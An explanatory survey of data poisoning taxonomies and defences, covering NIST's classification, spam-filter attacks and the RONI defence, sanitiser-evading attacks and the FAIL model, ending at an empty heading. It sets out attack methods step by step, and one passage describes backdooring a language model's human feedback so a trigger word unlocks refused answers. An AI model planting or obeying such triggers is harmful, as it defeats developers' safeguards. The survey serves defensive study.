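# Taxonomies of data poisoning attacks and how they match defences to threats

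## How training data is poisoned and how attackers are described

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds, removes or changes training examples so that the trained system makes mistakes, sometimes specific ones the attacker has chosen. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, recommender systems, malware detectors and language models, mostly in experiments.

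There are now hundreds of poisoning attacks and defences, and researchers sort them by threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources the attacker has. A taxonomy of poisoning groups attacks with similar threat models. Its value to a defender depends on whether the groups also show which defence to use.

### Why contributors can influence a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means choosing the parameters that minimise the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training examples. Each example adds a term to the loss and so pulls the parameters towards values that fit it. The calculation treats planted examples the same way as honest ones, so anyone who can contribute data has some influence on the trained model.

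Many machine learning systems depend on data from strangers. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that many organisations lack the time and money to gather and label data themselves, so they take it from outside sources they cannot vouch for. Recommender systems need ratings, clicks and purchases from the public. In *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe sellers who pay crowds of people a small fee for each fraudulent rating. Developers of language models collect text from across the web, sometimes using published lists of addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content.

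Systems that keep learning after release are especially exposed to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues give three real cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day after users had taught it offensive language. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to retrain its spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of a family of ransomware until the service misclassified it. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they also cite work in which an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models.

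Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input at the time of use. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an online marketplace. Tampering with one shopper's browsing history can change what that shopper sees during the current session, whereas planting fraudulent reviews or purchase records in the training data changes the model, and so changes what it recommends to many shoppers over a long period. Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and later supplies inputs containing it.

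### The attacker's problem as a formula

Let $D$ be the honest training data, $D_M$ the malicious examples and $B$ the attack budget, which is the most that the attacker may add, remove or change. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L$ for the training loss and $A$ for whatever the attacker wants to maximise. For an attacker who adds examples, the problem is

$$\max_{D_M:\ |D_M|\le B} A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D\cup D_M,\ \theta).$$

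The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains on honest and malicious data together to find the parameters $\theta^*$ with the smallest loss. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who chooses $D_M$ knowing that the victim will train this way, and judges the outcome by $A$. This is a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem. Cinà and colleagues use nearly the same formula, with a set of permitted changes in place of a simple count.

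The common kinds of attack differ mainly in $A$:

- In an availability attack, $A$ is the model's error on clean examples in general. The attacker wants a system that errs so often that it is useless. Such an attack is indiscriminate, meaning that it singles out no particular input.
- In a targeted attack, $A$ rewards wrong outputs on chosen inputs, users or items, and usually also rewards correct outputs everywhere else, so that the system seems to work. Poisoning that causes the errors the attacker wants while the system otherwise works is an integrity attack.
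- A backdoor attack is an integrity attack with the same two rewards, except that the wrong outputs must appear on inputs that carry the trigger.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, a 2023 paper on how poisoning interacts with a model's settings, leaves $A$ open. The attacker injects a fixed number of points to maximise any objective over a chosen set of target examples.

The constraint on $D_M$ also varies. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels and can only slightly change the examples themselves, so each poisoned example looks correctly labelled. Some researchers measure the attacker's budget by the size of the changes. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker only shifts the recorded outcomes of real data points, with a cap on the total shift. The model is a regression, which predicts a number,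 trained on 100 points. The attacker optimised against one known set of examples, and the damage carried over to a separate test set.

The two-level problem is hard because the attacker can only judge a candidate $D_M$ by working out what the victim would learn from it. Moving one malicious example changes $\theta^*$, so in principle the attacker must then retrain the model from scratch. Cinà and colleagues note that the two levels also conflict, because the victim minimises error and the attacker maximises it, on data from the same source. Even when the attacker may only flip labels, finding the best ones to flip is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

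If the victim's model is simple enough that its training problem has an exact solution, calculus gives the direction in which $\theta^*$ moves when a malicious point moves. The attacker can then move the point step by step to increase the damage. Early attacks on support vector machines, which classify by drawing a boundary between two groups of points, worked this way. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that these methods required an exact solution, which neural networks do not offer.

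Attackers of neural networks therefore approximate the solution. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes one procedure that alternates between training the model until the loss stops falling and adjusting the malicious data against the resulting model. MetaPoison, an attack on image classifiers, tracks the effect of the malicious data through the training process and uses several networks at once so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one. A later attack, Witches' Brew, avoids much of this calculation. It alters images so that a training step that reduces the loss on them also moves the model closer to the mistake the attacker wants. This saved enough computation to allow the first targeted poisoning of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

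All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see the victim's model and data. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the model and its training data, and in a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about either. An attacker who cannot see the real system trains a surrogate model on whatever similar data is available, solves the two-level problem against the surrogate, and submits the resulting examples to the real system. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) found, in experiments on linear and non-linear classifiers, that whether such an attack transfers depends mainly on the target model's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

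Researchers label surrogate attacks differently. Cinà and colleagues classify them as black-box, while acknowledging that the attacker knows something about the data or the model. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the same method under grey-box attacks. A defence said to resist black-box attacks may therefore have been tested against an attacker with quite good information.

### A worked example: fake ratings

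Suppose that a shop displays the mean of each item's ratings, from one to five stars, and that an item has 100 honest ratings averaging 3.0. The mean is a very small machine-learning model. It has one parameter, and its training loss is the sum of squared differences between that parameter and the ratings. The victim's problem has an exact solution, so the attacker can calculate in advance what $k$ fake fives will do:

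$$\theta^* = \frac{300+5k}{100+k} = 3+\frac{2k}{100+k}.$$

Ten fake fives raise the mean to 3.18, and 100 raise it to 4.0. Each additional fake has less effect than the one before. Raising the mean to 4.5 would take 300, and no number would bring it to 5.

The attack is targeted because the attacker's goal is to raise the score of this one item. To choose the best strategy, the attacker only needs to know that the shop averages its ratings and that the maximum is five. Knowing the number and mean of the honest ratings only helps the attacker estimate how many fake ratings are needed. The attacker's control is limited to opening accounts and rating from them. The budget is 10 or 100 fake ratings, which make up 9% or 50% of the data once added.

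An attacker's control (the kinds of changes they can make) is separate from their budget (how many changes they can make). Suppose the honest ratings consist of 10 ones, 20 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives, with a mean of 3. An attacker who can delete ratings raises the mean to 3.22 by removing the 10 ones. An attacker who can only add ratings raises it to 3.18 by adding ten fives, though both make ten changes.

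Suppose the shop displays the median instead, the middle value when the ratings are sorted. This changes the loss in the formula from squared differences to absolute ones. The results below use the same honest ratings.

| Fake fives | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 3 |
| 39 | 3.56 | 3 |
| 41 | 3.58 | 4 |
| 81 | 3.90 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 5 |

The median cancels the smaller attack completely but does worse than the mean against 100 fakes. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Here, an attacker who learns of the median only has to save up for 41 accounts.

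The protection also depends on the honest data. If 50 people had given one star and 50 had given five, the mean and the median would again both be 3, but a single fake five would raise the median to 5 and the mean only to 3.02.

### Three kinds of defence

Sanitisation means finding and removing suspect data before training. The shop might delete ratings from accounts that opened on the same day and rated only this item. The method depends on poisoned examples looking different from honest ones, and the defender loses any honest data mistaken for poisoned data.

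Robust training is designed so that poisoned data does little harm even if it stays in the training set. Using the median is a simple example. Another is the trimmed loss, which ignores the examples that fit worst, though these can be genuine. If ten of the shop's 110 ratings are fake fives, a trimmed loss set to keep the 100 best-fitting ratings would drop the ten genuine one-star ratings, because they are further from the mean than the fakes are, and the score would rise to 3.4.

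A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction or push error above a bound. For example, one can prove that adding any 39 ratings to the honest ratings in the table leaves the median at 3.

### The vocabulary of NIST AI 100-2 E2025

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that sets out a common terminology for attacks on machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the March 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, and their classification of poisoning draws on the framework of Cinà and colleagues.

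The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to inputs, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each, it classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Vassilev and colleagues recognise three goals for attacks on predictive systems: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. The first two correspond to the availability and integrity attacks above. Privacy compromise means extracting confidential information about the model or its training data. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack with that aim in 2022. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoning helps an attacker infer general properties of the training data, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute, so the distinction between poisoning and privacy attacks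 has become less clear.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of the inputs at the time of use, control of the source code, the ability to query the model, and "label limit". The last is a restriction meaning that the attacker cannot choose labels, which distinguishes clean-label from ordinary poisoning. The taxonomy classifies attacker knowledge as white-, grey- or black-box, and includes knowledge of the defence in the white-box case. It acknowledges that white-box assumptions are very strong, but justifies them as a test against the worst possible attacker.

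Poisoning of predictive systems then falls into four classes, each with its own mitigations.

| Class | Effect | What the attacker controls | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Errors on inputs of all kinds | Part of the training data, with or without labels | Monitoring of accuracy; sanitisation; robust training |
| Targeted poisoning | Errors on a few chosen inputs | Part of the training data, usually without labels | Access controls; sanitisation and validation; records of where data came from; differential privacy |
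| Backdoor poisoning | Errors on inputs with the trigger | Part of the training data, and inputs at the time of use | Sanitisation; reconstruction of the trigger; inspection and repair of the model; certificates |
| Model poisoning | Any of these effects | The model's parameters, or updates to them | Filtering of updates; limits on their size; differential privacy; inspection of the model |

Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice because accuracy falls visibly. However, a defender who relies on this drop discovers the attack only after training, or even after release. Most proposed defences try to act earlier.

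A targeted attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the same monitoring helps little. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cite an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. Much of what they recommend is ordinary computer security, such as restricting who can change the data and checking that it hasn't been tampered with. The exception is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record, including a poisoned one, can affect the outcome. It usually makes the model less accurate.

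Research on backdoors has produced by far the most defences. Some try to find the trigger by searching for a small pattern that reliably pushes inputs into one class. Others examine the trained model for signs of tampering and then retrain or prune it. Most of this work concerns image classifiers and triggers of fixed appearance, and it is doubtful that it extends to triggers that vary with the input. Sanitising the data is also less effective against backdoors when the attacker has poisoned only a relatively small part of it, as a stealthy attacker can.

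Model poisoning is the corruption of the model itself, or of the updates that participants send during shared training. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) likewise distinguishes manipulating the data from modifying the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the parameters. The usual defence is to reject updates that look malicious and combine the rest, but attackers have evaded it by designing updates that stay within the filter's limits. Defending against a supplier who has tampered with the training code is an open problem, according to the paper.

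The generative part of the taxonomy keeps the three goals and adds a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get around a developer's restrictions on a model's output. An attacker can do this through poisoning, for example by planting a backdoor in the human feedback used for training so that a chosen word unlocks answers the model would otherwise refuse.

These systems have a separate taxonomy largely because of how developers build them. One organisation trains a general model on data from the web, others adapt it, and others put it into products, so poisoned data can enter at several stages and poisoned models can pass from one firm to the next. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of each file, so that developers can check that nobody has replaced the content since publication. They also mention filtering,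 but admit that poisoned examples may be very difficult to find in a very large body of text. They advise developers to design applications as if the model were untrustworthy. The mitigations, previously listed under particular classes of attack, are here in one short list that covers both data poisoning and model poisoning and refers back to the predictive part for the rest.

### When a classification helps a defender

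Nguyen and colleagues complained that researchers had produced many countermeasures for recommender systems without systematically linking them to the properties of attacks, which made it difficult or impossible to judge whether a given countermeasure would work. Their complaint suggests that a taxonomy of poisoning is useful for defence if the same defence stops all the attacks in a class. If a defence stops only some of them, the definition of the class omits a property that matters.

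Backdoor poisoning, as NIST defines it, does poorly on this test. Vassilev and colleagues report two sanitisation methods that look for clusters or outliers in a model's internal representation of the training data. Both methods were effective on image classifiers but failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Both attacks are backdoors, so a defender who knew only the class would have chosen wrongly in one of the two settings. Budget causes the same problem in the example of the shop's ratings. The attackers with ten and 100 fake accounts have the same goal, level of knowledge and form of control, but the median stops only the attacker with ten.

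## Spam filters: the first three-axis classification

Spam filters are an easy target for poisoning because anyone can send email and many filters retrain on the mail they receive. They also provided the main test case for one of the earliest classifications of attacks on machine learning. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed three axes, with a network intrusion detector as the example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) revised the axes and applied them to a working spam filter.

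### Three axes and eight cells

The classification has three axes with two options each, which gives eight types of attack. The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained system already gets wrong. The second axis is the security violation. In the 2010 version, an integrity attack gets harmful input past the filter, and an availability attack makes the filter block legitimate input. The third axis is specificity, which runs from targeted attacks on one message to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of messages.

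| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Train the filter to block one legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any of several spam messages | Train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one person's inbox |
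| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam message will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

Poisoning attacks fall into the four causative cells. As an example of a causative integrity attack, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message made of the same words in a different order. A filter that ignores word order can't tell the two apart, so if it trains on the first as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the second through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer pads spam with ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

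The exploratory cells mostly contain evasion attacks. An exception is flooding, in which the attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail.

"Availability" had a broader meaning in 2006, when it covered attacks that cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. The NIST taxonomy is closer to this older sense. An attack that blocks a single legitimate email is therefore an availability attack in the 2010 scheme, but NIST classes it as targeted poisoning because the filter still works for everyone else's mail.

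The taxonomy has no axis for the attacker's knowledge or budget. Barreno and colleagues cautiously assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data. For the budget, they cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li, which shows that an attacker who controls a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. For a target of 5% error, that is 4.8% of the data. The theorem covers all four causative cells, so it doesn't help a defender choose between them.

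The 2006 paper also included a table matching defences to kinds of attack. It listed regularisation, a penalty on complex models, against all four kinds of causative attack, because a constrained model would leave the attacker less to exploit. Against the two targeted kinds it added randomisation. If the position of the filter's decision boundary is partly random, an attacker has more difficulty moving it past a particular message, but the filter also makes more mistakes on ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues called these ideas speculative and left testing them to future research.

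### How SpamBayes scores a message

The first tests of causative availability attacks on a real spam filter came in 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token a spam score. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails ("ham") in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The raw score is

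$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

A word that appears only in spam scores 1, and a word that appears only in ham scores 0. To avoid relying on a word it has rarely seen, SpamBayes mixes this with a default score $x$:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w),$$

where $N(w)$ is the number of training emails containing the word and $s$ sets the weight of the default.

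For a new email, the filter takes up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores and combines them, treating each as independent evidence, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as ham, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a spam label, because a user who has to go through the unsure messages gains little from the filter.

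The formula shows that a small number of emails can do so much damage mainly by changing the scores of words that are rare in the training mail. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word appears in ten of the ham messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.91. If the same emails also contain a common word that appears in 2,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35.

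### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get emails into the training set and write anything in the body, but has little control over the headers. They also assume that the victim always correctly labels these emails as spam, which makes the attacks clean-label.

Adding a word to an attack email doesn't affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, so extra words never hurt the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word, or in practice a dictionary. An attacker who knows which email to block can get the same effect on it with only the words in that email. Nelson and colleagues call these the dictionary attack and the focused attack. Both are causative availability attacks, but the dictionary attack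 is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted.

They tested the dictionary attack on training sets of up to 10,000 emails, half of them spam. One version used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. At that point, most users would be better off turning the filter off, and the spammer succeeds if they do.

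With 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. A defender counting messages might miss this, but monitoring the volume of text would reveal it immediately.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the focused attack with a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing the competitor's name, products and employees. In the experiments, the attacker guessed each word of the target email with a fixed probability and added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 (the paper gives this as 16%, but it is 6%). Guessing 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the target emails. With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

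### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a sanitisation method called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests what each message does to the filter before allowing it into the training set. In the 2010 version, the defender starts with about 1,000 labelled emails and proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside 50 emails for calibration. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 training emails and 100 quiz emails.
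2. For each new message, train one filter on the 100 training emails and another on the same emails plus the new message.
3. Run both filters on the quiz emails and record the change in the number of ham and spam messages labelled correctly. Average the changes over the three pairs.
4. Do the same for the calibration emails, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the new message if either average is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

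The training sets must be small, because one message among 10,000 would have almost no visible effect. In the 2008 version, which used training sets of 20 emails and validation sets of 50, each dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most damaging ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4.

Barreno and colleagues ran the 2010 version against attacks that made up 1% of the training mail. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that the filter labelled as ham. For the focused attack, it counts only the targeted emails.

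| Attack | Before RONI | After RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary: English words | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary: Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary: all possible tokens | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused: half the words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused: all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary email, and the filter then performed as well as if there had been no attack. Against the focused attack, it removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Even then, the filter labelled 66% of the targets as spam.

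The difference arises because the quiz emails are a sample of ordinary mail, so the quiz estimates the filter's error on mail in general, which the dictionary attack tries to increase. The focused attack only tries to increase the error on one future email, which isn't in the quiz and may have little in common with the emails that are. RONI catches somewhat more of the focused attack when the attacker knows more of the target's words, probably because more of them also occur in the quiz. To do much better, the defender would need some idea of which messages are under attack, and later researchers built a targeted variant of RONI that uses such information.

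RONI is an early, clear example of a defence that works against one class of attack in a taxonomy but fails against an adjacent class. The two attacks have the same influence, security violation and, in this test, budget, but they differ in specificity. Someone who knew only that RONI measures average accuracy could have used that difference to predict which attack it would miss.

RONI also increased training time about a hundredfold, and it may reject genuine examples of a new type of spam because they look unlike anything in the quiz. Without any attack, it discarded about 3% of honest mail. Barreno and colleagues considered it an open question whether the defence's benefits outweighed these drawbacks in practice.

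Nelson and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes less computation. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and ham together, so the defender can hold back half the training mail and use it to reset the two cut-off scores. With this change, the filter no longer labelled any ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

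### Attackers who plan around the defence

RONI's perfect record against the dictionary attack comes from tests on emails that nobody had designed to evade it. Nelson and colleagues said an attacker could adjust the attacks to evade checks on email size or word distribution, but they chose not to pursue that arms race. An attacker who knew about RONI might, for instance, split the dictionary across many shorter emails so that each did less harm, though this would require a larger budget.

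Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined what happens when the attacker does plan around the defence. RONI was not among the methods they tested. They chose five sanitisers, each of which discards the 5% of examples in each class that look most unusual by its own measure:

- L2 measures how far an example is from the average of its class.
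- Slab measures the same distance, but only along the line between the averages of the two classes.
- Loss measures how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example.
- SVD measures how much of the example lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data.
- k-NN measures the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The target model was a linear support vector machine trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron spam data, with a test error of about 3%. The attacker could add about 124 emails, or 3% of the training set. Koh and colleagues tested each attack against the five defences one at a time and scored it by its result against the most effective defence, so a successful attack had to work against all five.

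Their attacks rely on two ideas. One is to put the poisoned examples close together. The k-NN defence looks for examples that are far from their neighbours, so it misses a tight cluster. Clustering also helps against the SVD and loss defences, since both are fitted to data that includes the cluster. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not limit the attacker in their setting. If the filter is fixed and its region of acceptable examples is convex, an attacker can use copies of just two poisoned examples, one per class, to produce any model that many different ones could produce. The attacker can also add a little noise to each copy so that a defender can't remove them by deleting exact duplicates.

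L2 and slab are harder to fool this way because a small cluster hardly moves the average of a class. Against these defences, the attacker treats the defence as a constraint and looks for the most damaging examples that the sanitiser would accept. In the notation of the attacker's two-level problem, this means limiting $D_M$ to examples that pass the filter.

Koh and colleagues developed three ways to approximate the solution. The influence attack moves the poisoned examples step by step, like the early attacks on support vector machines, but brings them back inside the acceptable region after each step. The other two start from "decoy" parameters, which describe a bad model that nevertheless fits the training data fairly well. The KKT attack calculates which examples would make the victim's training end up near the decoy. The min-max attack repeatedly adds an example that the current model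 fits badly but the decoy fits well. Because the attacker knows roughly which model the victim will end up with, they can choose poisoned examples that this model fits well and so get past the loss filter.

| Attack | Enron test error with 3% poisoned data | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

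An older version of the min-max attack was designed to evade the L2 and slab defences but not the loss filter, and it produced only 10.0% error when the loss filter was in place. The newer attack produced 23.7% error with the same data, victim and budget, and the main change was that it was also designed to evade the loss filter. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the defences.

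The experiments also tested regularisation, one of the defences that Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006. When attacks targeted the L2 filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the damage. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily constrained model cannot easily fit the honest and poisoned examples at once, so it fits the honest ones worse. Regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter catch more poisoned examples, but it did badly in these experiments as a general defence against causative attacks.

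Under the broader 2006 meaning of availability, these attacks are in the same cell as the dictionary attack because they are causative, indiscriminate and intended to increase the overall error. Sanitisation works against attackers in this cell who ignore the defence, but not against those who plan for it. The three axes don't distinguish between these attackers, so anyone matching the cell with a defence needs to state what the attacker knew when the defence was tested.

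Koh and colleagues made that attacker unusually powerful in these experiments by letting it see the honest training data and the test set, and choose the labels of the poisoned examples, which the spammer attacking SpamBayes could not do. The poisoned "emails" were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable text, so a person might have spotted them. The influence attack's effect also varied with the data. It raised error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, but had no appreciable effect on handwritten ones and sevens, where earlier work had proved that L2 and slab together limit the damage at such budgets.

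Koh and colleagues then had the victim train with a different loss function, or with a single quick pass through the data, without telling the attacker. The attacks still worked against four of the sanitisers, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. An attacker has to predict the victim's model accurately to get past the loss filter, but needs to know much less about the model to get past the other four.

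## The FAIL model: four kinds of attacker knowledge and control

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box don't specify which parts of a system the attacker knows, so they can't describe differences like the one Koh and colleagues found between sanitisers.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public, but the company collects the training data privately from customers' machines. The detector bases its decisions on measurable properties of a program, called features. Some are well known, such as the system calls the program makes, and others are secret, such as a reputation score. An attacker of this detector is neither white-box nor black-box. "Grey-box" fits, but it would also fit if the features were public and the architecture secret. Researchers also use "black-box" inconsistently.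 In one evasion paper, the black-box attacker knows every feature, while in another the attacker knows only the raw files.

### Features, algorithm, instances and leverage

Suciu and colleagues replace the single scale with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. Let $\mathbf{x}=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the features of an example.

| Dimension | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Features | $R=\{x_i : x_i \text{ is readable}\}$ | The features the attacker knows |
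| Algorithm | $A'$ | The learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack |
| Instances | $S'$ | The labelled training examples the attacker holds |
| Leverage | $W=\{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}$ | The features the attacker can change |

($A'$ is unrelated to the attacker's objective $A$ in the earlier formula.) For the malware detector, $R$ leaves out the reputation score, $A'$ can match the company's algorithm, and the attacker has to get $S'$ from another source.

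Knowledge matters because the attacker tests the poison on a surrogate model, trained by running $A'$ on $S'$ with the features in $R$. If the algorithm, data or features differ from the victim's, poison that works on the surrogate may fail on the real system. Most research on whether attacks transfer, including the work of Demontis and colleagues on surrogate complexity, has varied the algorithm. Limited leverage constrains even an attacker who knows everything, because the features the attacker can't change may cancel the effect of those they do. The attacker then needs more poisoned examples.

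$R$ and $W$ need not match. An attacker may be able to read a public severity rating but not edit it, or may influence a secret feature indirectly.

Suciu and colleagues treat the attacker's goal and budget as constraints, separate from the four dimensions. They distinguish three kinds of constraint. Success constraints define what the attack must achieve, such as a particular wrong label for the target. Defence constraints are limits the attacker stays within to avoid detection, such as a cap on the harm that any one poisoned example does. Budget constraints limit the attacker's resources, including the number of poisoned examples.

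### Gaps in earlier papers

Suciu and colleagues look for hidden assumptions in a paper about an attack by asking, for each dimension, whether the paper specifies the attacker's limits and whether it tests the attack under different limits. They applied these two questions to nine papers, five on attacks against trained models and four on poisoning or backdoors. Their answers give the following totals.

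| Dimension | Papers that specify the limits | Papers that test them |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 5 of 9 | 2 |
| Algorithm | 8 of 9 | 7 |
| Instances | 6 of 9 (irrelevant to the other 3) | 4 |
| Leverage | 4 of 9 | 3 |

None of the four poisoning and backdoor papers tested an attacker with partial knowledge of the features. An early attack on support vector machines required the attacker to know and control every feature, but the paper describing the attack never stated this requirement.

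The FAIL model classifies defences on each dimension by whether they keep something secret and whether they harden the system, making an attack more difficult. Suciu and colleagues examined only four defences, two of which, RONI and an early certified defence, are against poisoning. Both work only on the instances dimension. RONI relies on secrecy, and the certified defence relies on both secrecy and hardening. Neither hides any features or restricts which ones an attacker can change.

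### StingRay

To try out the four dimensions, Suciu and colleagues built StingRay, a targeted, clean-label poisoning attack. Suppose an attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware detector to classify it as benign. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate detector by running $A'$ on $S'$.
2. Choose a benign app from $S'$ whose features are already close to those of the malicious app.
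3. Copy a few of the malicious app's features into the benign one. In the experiments, this was ten features per app.
4. Discard the altered app if adding it to the training data does too much harm by itself.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the poisoned apps made so far. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough of them and the surrogate classifies the malicious app as benign, or until the budget runs out.
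6. Release the poisoned apps only if the attack worked on the surrogate and its overall performance has hardly fallen.

Each poisoned app copies a different random selection of the malicious app's features, so each looks fairly ordinary, but together they train the detector to associate those features with benign software.

The attack fails if the poisoned apps aren't labelled benign. Suciu and colleagues therefore built real apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, whose antivirus engines had supplied the detector's original labels. Of 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal rated benign, 89% were still rated benign.

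They attacked four systems. The first is an image classifier, and the second is Drebin, an Android malware detector. The third uses tweets and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The fourth predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, based on signs such as misconfigured servers and appearances on blacklists. The table shows the results when the attacker has full knowledge. The performance ratio is the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's, so 1 means no visible damage.

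| System | Algorithm | Method of poisoning | Maximum poisoned examples | Average used | Success | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Neural network | Add slightly altered images | 64 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Android malware | Linear support vector machine | Add altered apps | 425 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Exploits | Linear support vector machine | Tweet about known vulnerabilities | 20 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
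| Breaches | Random forest | Get organisations onto blacklists | 50 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

The exploit predictor resisted best because its design limits the attacker's leverage. Attackers can post tweets but can't add or edit entries in the public vulnerability databases, so they can't make another vulnerability look enough like the target. The 34% attack success rate against the breach predictor combines two scenarios. Success was 5% when the attacker could influence few of the features that track an organisation's record over time, and 63% when they could influence more.

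### Success when the attacker knows or controls less

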